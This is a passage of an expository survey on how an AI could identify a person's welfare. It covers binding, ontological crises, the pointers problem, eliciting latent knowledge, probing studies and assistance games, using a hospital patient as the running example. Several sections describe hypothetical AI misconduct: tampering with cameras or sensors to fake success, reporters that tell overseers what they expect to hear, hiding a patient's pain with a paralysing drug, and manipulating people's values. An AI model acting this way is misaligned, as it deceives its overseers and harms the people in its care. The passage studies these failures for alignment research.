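He also proves that such an agent would not change its utility function to one that made self-delusion attractive. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only if the change is strictly better by its current utility function. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the agent's reasons to his own for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts, using his model of the world, that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

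### Matching a description to the model

A designer can't write a utility function in terms of a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard therefore has the designer write specifications, which the agent later matches to structures in its model, a step he calls binding. In the first example, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", and it matched *r*. For agents in the physical world, he suggests specifications could identify particular people and properties such as health, wealth and happiness. A name and address, a physical description and some images could specify a person. His example of a utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise".

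This is very close to what Alice's designers need, and it requires no source code. But Hibbard assumes that the agent has a matching algorithm without explaining how it works, and cites existing research on recognising people and objects. Finding John Smith in a learned model is harder than recognising him in a photograph, because a photograph shows his face, whereas the model's information about him might be spread over thousands of variables that also help to predict the weather.

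The specification in the switch example works because exactly one variable is hidden. Hibbard points out that it would fail if there were no hidden variable or more than one. Alice's file could fail in either way, because the model might contain two women who fit the file equally well, or it might predict her groans and heart rate without any variable that corresponds to pain. So the agent has to identify both the person and the relevant state of that person in its model, and the word "healthy" needs as much interpretation as the name "John Smith".

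Hibbard thinks that people learn models of the world and then bind structures in them, such as the one representing their mother, to their motives. He says these bindings may change because people go on learning. An agent whose specification matches nothing in its model, he says, may fail or may keep learning in the hope of finding a match. In a 2013 note, he adds that the method needs an accurate model, since he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

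Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that an AI should learn human values statistically, because people can't describe them adequately with rules. Even if such an AI had bound its utility function to the right people, it could score well by changing them. Hibbard's remedy is a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. If an AI considered giving Alice a drug that made her want nothing but the drug, it could judge the result by what she wants today. This protects her only if the AI has bound "Alice today" to the right person and read her values correctly.

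### When the model changes

The general problem with binding is called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology, in his sense, is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. If a programmer defines a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer mean anything. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model might not include them at all.

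AIXI escapes the crisis, because its goal concerns only its perceptions and these keep the same form whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this solution because we care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. He looks instead for a map φ from each state of the new model to the states of the old one, so that the agent can score a new state by translating it:

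U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U_old(*t*)

Here φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *t*.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the old and new models. With these maps, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The reverse should work too, and the two models should agree about what the agent will see. His program searches for the pair that minimizes the total mismatch.

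De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's original model gives the corridor four cells, but it then discovers that there are five. It can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The middle columns below give the map from the best of ten runs. The last column shows what would have happened if the goal had been the third cell of the old corridor, a case de Blanc does not discuss.

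| Cell in the new model | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third old cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can still identify the right end after the change because it recognises that cell by sight. But an agent sent to the third of four cells would now go to the fourth of five, which makes sense if the designer meant "one step from the right end" but not if he meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old model, so the designer never had to choose between them. Similarly, a designer who writes "pain" may never have had to choose between the damage signal and the distress it usually causes, and an agent whose new model separates them would have to choose for him.

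De Blanc also requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If Alice and another patient play exactly the same part in the model, we can't tell from the structure which of them was Alice. He calls his method ad hoc and says it works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones.

Demski's proposal handles the crisis by keeping the original training examples and relearning the classifier from them when the world-model changes, without needing new labels. For Alice, the designers would keep the recordings of her good and bad nights and reinterpret them using each new model. This avoids translating an outdated concept of pain, though the problem with the nurses' labels remains. Alice's values may also refer to variables in her model of the world, not the agent's, a difficulty known as the pointers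 problem.

### Finding preferences in a physical world

Hibbard's agent needs a human to write a specification for each thing it should care about. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to remove this requirement. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everybody's preferences. Economists had already written it as a formula, but they took the list of individuals and their utility functions as given, and a purely physical description of the world includes no such list. Oesterheld wanted a formula that works out from the physical state of the world alone who has preferences and what those preferences are.

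For simplicity, Oesterheld uses worlds like cellular automata, which consist of cells that change state according to fixed rules. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which black and white squares form patterns that move and reproduce. He defines a structure as the content of some finite set of cells at some time step, so two Alices running the same code in different rooms would count as two structures. He includes the time step so that a structure can have preferences about itself without having the same preferences about every identical structure that ever exists.

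To find out what a structure wants, he turns around an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with goals. Oesterheld starts from the thing itself and asks which goals would explain it. He imagines that someone chose the structure in order to maximise a utility function *u*, and applies Bayes' theorem:

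P(*u* | structure) = P(structure | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(structure)

P(structure | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would pick this structure, so it is high for structures that are good at maximising *u*. P(*u*) is the prior plausibility of the goal, which Oesterheld suggests should be higher for simpler goals. The chooser is hypothetical, and he accepts that no "true intentions" exist apart from the structure.

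This calculation resembles a problem that Orseau and Ring studied in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where the environment performs all of an agent's computations. Oesterheld says their evaluation of such agents is closely related to his P(structure | *u*).

### A worked example

This example of how the formula works is invented, because Oesterheld gives no numerical one. Suppose a patch of cells can hold one of four patterns, A, B, C or D. Only A keeps a nearby lamp cell on, and the patch holds A. The three candidate goals are keeping the lamp on, keeping it off, and not caring. A chooser that cares about the lamp is only approximately rational, so it sometimes picks a pattern that does not suit its goal.

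| Possible goal | Prior | Probability of choosing A | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.54 |
| Lamp off | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Doesn't care | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.38 |

The products add up to 0.325, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. Keeping the lamp on rises from a probability of 0.25 to 0.54.

If B and C would also keep the lamp on, a chooser who wants it on has three good patterns to pick from, so the probability that it picks A falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The other two probabilities stay the same, and the posterior for "lamp on" drops to 0.33. Oesterheld wants this effect because he does not think a structure prefers an outcome merely because it happens. Entropy, for instance, increases around almost everything, but we don't usually conclude that everything wants more entropy.

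The structure's welfare is the average of the possible utility functions, weighted by their posteriors:

U(structure) = Σ P(*u* | structure) × *u*(*h*)

where *h* is now the entire history of the world. If a satisfied lamp goal is worth 1, a frustrated one is worth 0 and indifference is always worth 0, pattern A has a welfare of 0.54 when the lamp stays on and 0.08 when it goes off. A pattern that did nothing in particular would have most of its probability on "doesn't care", and so would make little difference to which history is better. This is how Oesterheld avoids having to decide in advance what counts as alive or conscious.

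The method measures how well history satisfies a structure's preferences, not how the structure feels. If someone sincerely preferred the pill that cures his friend, the formula would assign him higher welfare in the world where he grieves for a friend who has in fact been cured. An AI that used the formula for Alice would protect her from pain to the extent that she is built to avoid it.

### What the formula needs and whom it covers

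Oesterheld acknowledges several obstacles to using his formula. It is incomputable, even for simulated cellular automata, because it sums over every possible utility function and uses a prior that no computer can calculate exactly. Applying it to our world would also require translating it into real physics and supplying full information about the world at the level of particles. The formula depends on an account of what a rational chooser would pick, and decision theorists disagree about that in cases such as Counterfactual Mugging. Because nobody can run the formula, it is hard to tell whether it has absurd consequences, such as trivial agents with trivial preferences outweighing everybody else.

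The demand for particle-level information matters most for Alice, because her designers wanted to manage without her source code, and a complete physical description of her brain contains at least as much information as the code would. Oesterheld's method therefore starts from something even harder to obtain than the code, instead of replacing the code with evidence. It addresses the next problem, that designers who had the code might still not know what it shows about her. Observers who knew only her behaviour might use the same theorem to compare guesses about her goals, and Oesterheld mentions asking an organism what it would do as one way to predict its behaviour. But those observers would again be relying on reports and records, which can mislead.

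The full formula adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

Total = Σ over times Σ over structures Σ over *u* of P(*u* | structure) × *u*(*h*)

This includes every finite set of cells, whether or not anyone would call it an individual. If the formula could be applied to people, it would count Alice, Alice without her left hand, and Alice together with her chair. Oesterheld relies on irrelevant structures being indifferent, but Alice without her left hand is still good at pursuing most of Alice's goals, so Alice would probably count many times over. Larger creatures might also count more often than small ones. He also sets aside the problem of comparing different individuals' utilities. Doubling every number in one structure's utility function doesn't change its preferences, but it doubles its influence on the total.

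None of these sums singles Alice out. In principle, an AI could count only the welfare of the structure that is Alice, although Oesterheld does not propose this. Somebody would then have to specify which particles make her up, and update the specification as she moves, eats and breathes. Hibbard's specification, with its name, address and photographs, is meant to identify a person, but it depends on the matching algorithm that he leaves out. Other researchers have since proposed ways to pick out one user from recorded data.

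## When welfare is a hidden variable: the pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge

A designer who writes "Alice is free of pain" means it in terms of his own model of the world. Hibbard's agent has to match those words to something in a different model, which it learned itself. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), calls this kind of mismatch the main conceptual barrier to building AI that does what people want. He shows that it would arise even for a person who reasoned perfectly.

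### A person with a causal graph

Wentworth replaces the human being with a Bayesian agent, which gives a probability to everything it is unsure of and updates correctly on new evidence. The agent's world-model is a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. It picks the action *A* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)]

Here *X* stands for all the variables in the graph, *u* is the agent's utility function, and do(*A*) means that the agent brings *A* about rather than learning that *A* happened. Most of the variables are latent. People think in terms of trees, cars and other people, but their eyes receive only light, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

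Suppose a nurse is an agent of this kind and cares about Alice. (The example is not Wentworth's.) In her graph, arrows run from "injury" and "painkiller" to "Alice's pain", and from "Alice's pain" to "groans", "what Alice says" and "monitor reading". Another arrow runs from "somebody tampers with the monitor" to "monitor reading". The nurse can observe the groans, the words and the reading but not the pain, and her utility depends only on the pain. Tampering is useless to her because no arrow leads from it to the pain.

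Such an agent can also care about people it has never heard of. Wentworth compares its world-model to a computer program that computes a variable's value only when it is needed. If a decision affects only Alice, the nurse can compare her options by their effects on Alice, without calculating how everybody else is doing. Her utility function can therefore depend on variables she will never think about.

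### Variables that match nothing

An AI that wants to help the nurse has to lower "Alice's pain", a variable in the nurse's model. The pointers problem is to say what such variables correspond to in the world or in the AI's model, and what "correspond" means.

Some variables in a person's model of the world closely match something real. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. But someone might also want the ghosts of the dead to be happy. There are presumably no ghosts, and an AI that made him believe they were happy wouldn't be giving him what he wants. Even when the thing exists, more data of the same kind may not help to find it. Wentworth points out that a smile can turn out to be a rictus grin, and two faces that look the same can belong to people in very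 different states.

The AI could avoid the problem by adopting the nurse's model, where "pain" is well defined, but it would also adopt her mistakes. If she believes that motionless patients can't be in pain, the AI would count a paralysing drug as a painkiller. If the AI uses its own, more accurate model, that model may not contain the variable she cares about.

Asking people what they prefer doesn't help much. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds there is a genocide in a distant country, but most of the pictures don't show it. People give a low rank only to the worlds where they happen to see mass graves, so the AI may conclude that they want genocides kept out of the news. Asking them to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't help much either, because people can't foresee all of an action's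 consequences, and some actions won't fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern person's.

### Compressed pointers and depression

Demski, in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates this mismatch from other problems that readers had confused with it. One is the compressed pointer problem. Designers can't write down everything that people value, so they must give the AI a small amount of information that refers to those values and let it learn the rest. An AI can have the goal of cooperating with Alice before it knows much about her, and that goal is far simpler than a description of what she wants.

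A compressed pointer could therefore replace Alice's source code. But somebody still has to write it, usually as a loss function, the score that training is meant to minimise.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, whereas many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI's model contains all the symptoms and the links between them but no variable for depression, while people can't follow that much detail and want depression gone. The AI shouldn't just convince them that it has cured depression. It also shouldn't use their cruder model, because it would then treat people less well than it could. Pain might likewise divide into damage signals and distress.

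Wentworth would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good one always exists, and asks instead what the person who wants help could reasonably accept. We can have beliefs about how well the AI's estimate of depression tracks the truth, even though we can't compare the two. People already trust a good psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed somebody is over their own. Demski proposes that an AI should use models that we believe track the things we care about.

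For Alice, this means that her designers must expect the AI's estimate to rise and fall with her actual pain, even in unusual circumstances. They shouldn't require the estimate to agree with their own, because the AI could then meet this requirement by misleading them. The standard still depends on the designers' beliefs being correct. If they wrongly think that heart rate always reveals pain, they would approve an AI that reads heart rates.

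Demski also imagines a society where people explain honesty, hard work and not murdering one's relatives by the need to keep ancestral ghosts happy. Somebody who learned that there were no ghosts might keep all these values, or keep only the simple pleasures that had nothing to do with ghosts. She might also try to work out what she would have valued if nobody had told her about them. An AI could perhaps predict her choice, but she might not trust her own first reaction and might want help to think it through. One commenter was less worried, arguing that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts and that she would go on protecting her family.

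An AI that had translated Alice's values correctly might still try to change them. Demski considers a remedy close to Hibbard's, in which the AI serves Alice as she is at each moment. He notes that the AI's goal would then change whenever she did. Another remedy, which Demski tentatively attributes to Stuart Armstrong, is to delete from the AI's model every causal path by which it could manipulate her. Demski objects that the AI would then plan for a world that doesn't exist. If Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to manipulate, an AI that has deleted only its influence on Sally will expect the same words to affect them differently, so its plans may make no sense.

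### Kosoy's construction

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Wentworth's post and found the question important but not very new. She thought the main thing missing was that people learn. A person has a prior over many possible models of the world, rather than one fixed model, and the person's utility function has to make sense in all of them.

Kosoy's solution starts from what she calls an ontological model. This model describes the things the person cares about but is deliberately vague about how they behave. It consists of a set of states, a utility for each state and a rule for how actions change the state. The rule can give a range of probabilities where an ordinary model would give a single number.

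Each hypothesis in the person's prior is a more detailed model, and it comes with a map *m* from its own states to the states of the ontological model. Once the map has translated a hypothesis's predictions, they must fall within the ranges that the vague rule allows. The utility of a detailed state *s* is then

U(*s*) = U₀(*m*(*s*))

where U₀ is the utility function of the ontological model.

As an invented example, suppose an ontological model has two states, "in pain", worth 0, and "free of pain", worth 1. The model specifies only that a painkiller ends pain with a probability between 0.5 and 1. The table shows three hypotheses that someone might consider.

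| Hypothesis | States that its map counts as "in pain" | Chance that the painkiller works | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain is activity in damaged nerves | Those nerves are firing | 0.8 | Yes |
| Pain is a pattern in the brain | The pattern is present | 0.6 | Yes |
| Pain is a curse | The curse is in force | 0.2 | No |

Somebody with this ontological model can change her mind about nerves and brains without losing track of what she cares about. De Blanc's agent had to look for a map after its ontology changed, but here every hypothesis has a map from the start. However, the ontological model can never change. If painkillers worked only one time in five, she could never come to believe it, so the ranges have to be wide enough for anything she might need to learn.

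Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can be expected to learn when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. Suppose that a damage signal without distress is pain under one hypothesis but not under the other. If the agent gives each a probability of 0.5, a drug that removes only the distress has an expected utility of 0.5, which no experiment will change.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI helping Alice should use her prior as well as her utility function, because otherwise Alice would have no reason, in her own judgment, to switch it on. But if the AI starts from the same beliefs as Alice, and she already acts almost as well as those beliefs allow, it is hard to see how it could do better than she does. Kosoy answers that the AI can take different actions and make different observations. In particular, it can have a computer that it can program, which in effect lets it consider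 hypotheses too complicated for Alice.

The construction makes precise how a utility function can depend on a hidden variable while beliefs about that variable keep changing. The AI's designers would still have to find out Alice's ontological model and prior, which are no easier to read from her brain than her pain is.

### Asking in English

One commenter thought that a very capable AI would make much of this unnecessary, because it would know what people mean by English words, and designers could pick out the right variable in its model by saying "pain". Another commenter, writing after GPT-4 came out, thought this had largely happened already. A robot controlled by a language model passes the butter on the table when asked, and nobody has had to define butter mathematically.

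Wentworth replied that an AI can know what you mean without doing it. Suppose designers train an AI to get a button pressed as often as possible, and its user promises to press the button if the AI designs a fusion power generator for him. The AI may understand exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects he won't notice until after he has pressed the button.

The commenter accepted this but considered it a separate "motivation problem". An alien could talk with us until it fully shared our concept of happiness and still not care whether anybody was happy. Wentworth answered that designers who want to make the alien care need a training signal that rewards only happiness. Even if the right variable exists in the alien's mind, they can't build that signal until they know which variable it is or can refer to it in some other way.

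The butter example shows that language models can connect ordinary words to the right objects, often without being told how. But anyone at the table can see whether the butter has arrived, so people would soon notice if a model had learned the wrong thing. They can't check by looking when an AI reports that Alice is not in pain.

A third commenter noticed that "the AI understands what I mean" could describe two different abilities. An AI might know which thing in its own model the word "pain" refers to. Or it might be very good at predicting what people will say and do when they use the word, and so always know when a nurse would write "pain" on a chart. An AI with either ability would give the same answers as long as the nurse is right.

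### Two ways to answer "Is Alice in pain?"

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned a similar distinction into a research problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out the series whose forecast people would like best. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it showed a diamond whether or not the diamond was there. The predictor needs to represent the tampering somehow, or it could not forecast the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to get the AI to report facts like this, which its predictor represents but the camera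 doesn't show.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder cases. But very different reporters could answer all the simple cases correctly. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's calculations and reports whether it is there. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

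Christiano and colleagues do not discuss patients, but the same two reporters could answer questions about Alice.

| What happens | Direct translator's answer to "Is Alice in pain?" | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| She breaks her leg and groans | Yes | Yes |
| A painkiller works and she chats to a visitor | No | No |
| A drug paralyses her without relieving the pain | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, training provides no basis for preferring either reporter. An AI that then chose its plans with a human simulator would have an incentive to use the paralysing drug. Mistakes in the data make training favour the simulator. If nurses label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, a perfect translator agrees with 990 labels and a perfect simulator with all 1,000.

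### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a method for training the reporter, and a breaker tries to think of a possible world in which the method would fail. The failure needn't be likely, because they want a method that works in the worst case.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video with what really happened. (On Alice's ward, an actor could fake a comfortable night and then label the recording.) A simple human simulator would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an ideally careful observer, who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would do perfectly in training and still miss a trick that depended on physics no human understands.

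Another idea is to prefer the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor's model, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor described Alice molecule by molecule, imitating a nurse might take less code than specifying which arrangements of molecules are pain.

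The builder can also favour reporters that use the earliest possible results of the predictor's calculations. The predictor should calculate where the diamond is before it calculates what the camera will show, and a human simulator needs the predicted picture. The breaker replies with a robber who takes over the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether he will take it. A bad reporter can therefore answer "safe" using earlier results than an honest one needs. In Alice's case, a reporter could infer from the paralysing drug that the nurse would see no sign of pain, before the predictor had calculated whether Alice would feel any.

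Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to train the reporter partly by how useful it is for other tasks, such as predicting what people will say. It argues that a human simulator could be scrambled enough to be useless for those tasks and might still be simpler and faster than a direct translator.

These counterexamples show that nobody had a method guaranteed to avoid a human simulator, not that ordinary training would produce one. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at about 50%. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC's follow-up, aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will make it only appear to stay there.

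### Which questions have a clear answer

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew what was going on, such as whether the happy people on camera are actors, or whether somebody has kidnapped the original person and replaced her with a double.

This suggests a way to identify Alice without a theory of what makes her the same person from day to day. We only need the reporter's answer to why the woman in the bed looks like the woman who was there yesterday. Either nothing unusual happened or somebody deliberately replaced her with a lookalike. Christiano and colleagues use the same approach to decide whether a strawberry is genuine. They ask which plant it came from, which seed that plant grew from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. For Alice, the chain would lead back to the woman who was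 admitted to the hospital. Kripke thought a chain of speakers connects a name to its bearer without a full description of the bearer. The chain for Alice doesn't need a full description either, but it does need the reporter's answers to be truthful.

The approach can even work for some concepts that match nothing exactly. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI knows that viruses do. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer that there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to describe. If a terrorist poisoned the guests instead, the AI should answer that there was no miasma. The boundaries are fuzzy, and Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure.

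Alice's broken leg is a clear case of pain even if "pain" turns out to be as crude a concept as miasma. A damage signal without distress is a much less clear case, and training a reporter only on clear cases would not settle it. *core assumptions of elk* argues that ELK is solvable only if what people ask about is in some sense a natural concept for the predictor as well as for them. Otherwise there might be no natural difference between translating and simulating. Diamonds probably meet this condition. Pain meets it more easily if the AI needs a concept like it to predict what Alice will do.

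The predictor's task also has to require keeping track of Alice's pain. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the AI had done nothing. A direct translator should still report whether somebody then steals the diamond, but a predictor that only has to forecast sensor readings could do so perfectly without calculating what happens to the diamond. If the AI replaced the signals from Alice's room in this way, the predictor might contain nothing about her pain for even an honest reporter to translate.

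### Reading a model's knowledge from its activations

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models because they can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict some fact, such as whether a statement is true.

*Intention Collapse* (2026) describes Contrast-Consistent Search, an early method that Burns and colleagues used in 2022 to look for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The method needs no examples labelled true or false, which would be useful for Alice, since nobody has correct labels for her pain. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), Mallen and colleagues studied "quirky" language models that they had trained to make systematic errors in some contexts. *Intention Collapse* cites this work for the claim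 that something like the truth can be found in a model's activations when its answers are wrong. A benchmark for measurement tampering from the same year dealt with sensors instead of answers. Several measurements indicate success, and a detector has to determine whether the success is real.

More recent work measures how much more can be learned from a model's internals than from its observable outputs. Gekhman and colleagues found a relative gap of 40% on factual questions in 2025, according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026). Villuri and colleagues then asked how much of such a gap can be closed only by examining the internals.

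A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given 1,200 logic problems. Each consisted of some premises and a possible conclusion, and the model had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time.

A probe on its activations did far better. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of 30 types of argument, tested it on the remaining type, and repeated this for each type. They measured how often the probe scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The probe reached 0.964, and about 0.90 even when the invalid conclusions used almost the same words as the valid ones in a different order.

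This knowledge can also be read from the model's output, without a probe. Just before a language model answers, it gives each possible word a score, and the difference between its scores for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions at 0.887. The difference was larger for valid conclusions, but YES scored higher than NO for all conclusions, valid or not. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off between YES and NO, without retraining the model, its accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect.

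They also designed a task in which the model had to judge a statement about where an ant ended up after moving around a grid. Each false position was the true end of some other path, so the model could not tell from the position alone whether the statement was true.

| Task | Difference between YES and NO scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.980 | 0.989 |
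| Ant, short paths | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Ant, long paths | 0.54 | 0.58 |

On the long paths, the probe did little better than chance, presumably because the model had not computed where the ant was. On the short paths, the probe detected some knowledge that the scores did not reflect. For the larger model on the logic problems, the probe added almost nothing.

An AI that always reported "Alice is comfortable" could likewise be wrong for several reasons. Its scores might differ between good and bad nights but always favour "comfortable", in which case changing the cut-off would help. It might have worked out that she was in pain without this affecting its scores, in which case only a probe would reveal what it had worked out. Or it might never have worked out that she was in pain, so a probe would not help.

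These models are small compared with today's leading systems, and none had an incentive to deceive. Villuri and colleagues also warn about experiments in which models write free-form answers. In those experiments, a classifier using only ten features of the visible text matched or outperformed probes, and rough labels of which answers were correct could make models appear to have hidden knowledge.

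Their labels were exact because they knew which conclusions followed from the premises, so they could check every case, including the ones held out for testing. The human simulator, however, goes wrong in cases that nobody can check. For Alice, the labels would have to come from nurses or from Alice herself. A probe that predicted those labels perfectly might have found either a representation of her pain in the AI's activations or the AI's prediction of what the nurses would write down.

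## Assistance games: inferring one person's preferences from her behaviour

Besides learning about Alice from labels, an AI can watch what she accepts, refuses and asks for, and infer what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

### A shared reward that only one player knows

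An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function that a person's behaviour would maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in it. First, a robot that adopts this function as its own may watch a person get her morning coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. Its goal should be to maximise her reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, so it doesn't allow for her teaching the robot.

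In the game, a human H and a robot R both see the state of the world *s* and choose actions. They then receive the same reward:

reward = R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the human wants. It stays the same throughout the game, and only she knows it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and these probabilities, so it doesn't need to remember anything else about the past.

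The human and the robot share a reward, so she has a reason to teach it her preferences. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so working alone she would make two paperclips. From that choice, the robot would learn only that θ is above 0.5. If it had started with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, its average estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

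### Why did Alice refuse?

Suppose that Alice refuses a painful therapy. The pain may matter more to her than recovery, or she may want to recover but not expect the therapy to work. A third possibility is that she wants to recover and expects the therapy to work, but then she would seldom refuse it. The table uses invented numbers for these three possibilities.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that she refuses | Probability after one refusal | Probability after two |
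|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain matters more than recovery | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Recovery matters more, but she doesn't expect the therapy to work | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Recovery matters more, and she expects it to work | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Bayes' theorem gives the first row as

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.47 = 0.38

The refusal makes the third explanation unlikely but barely helps the AI choose between the other two. So the AI shows Alice good results from similar patients and offers the therapy again. If she had only doubted that it works, she would now probably accept. Suppose her chance of refusing is 0.9 if she minds the pain more, 0.2 if she only had doubts, and 0.1 under the third explanation. When she refuses again, the AI can be fairly confident that she minds the pain more.

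The second explanation concerns what Alice believes, but θ, the hidden parameter in the 2016 game, describes only what she wants, so a designer would have to add her beliefs to it. An AI that did not consider the second explanation would have given the first a probability of 0.78 after a single refusal, and might have stopped offering her a therapy she would have accepted.

### Somebody else at the controls

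The definition of the game includes the human as a player, and the robot sees her actions labelled as hers, so it never has to find her in the world. The game therefore solves identification by assumption. It also assumes away much of state reading, because both players see the state *s*. If Alice's pain is part of *s*, the robot can already see it. If her pain is part of θ, it can't change during the game.

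On a real ward, Alice might answer on a tablet, and her nephew might tap "refuse" while she sleeps. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent in the physical world, unlike a video game player, has no well-defined channels for input and output. The AI could allow for the nephew by assigning a 0.3 probability to his having the tablet. If he would always refuse, the first refusal then raises the probability that pain matters more to Alice from 0.20 to only 0.30.

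But to do this calculation, the AI needs a model that distinguishes Alice from "whoever uses the tablet", and the game doesn't include one. If the AI's goal refers to whoever fills the role of H, it refers to the nephew when he picks up the tablet. An AI with that goal might do better by giving the tablet to someone who is easier to please.

### Actions that cannot correct the robot

Even when the right person is acting, her actions may not be enough to show what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. For the shape the human wants, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good.

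Let *b* be the robot's initial probability for the shape she wants. If the robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone, a block at the side raises this probability to at most

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.2, the result is 0.33, so the other shape is still more probable and the robot completes it. The robot does the same if she puts a block on top instead. Whenever *b* is below one third, she can't stop the robot from completing the other shape.

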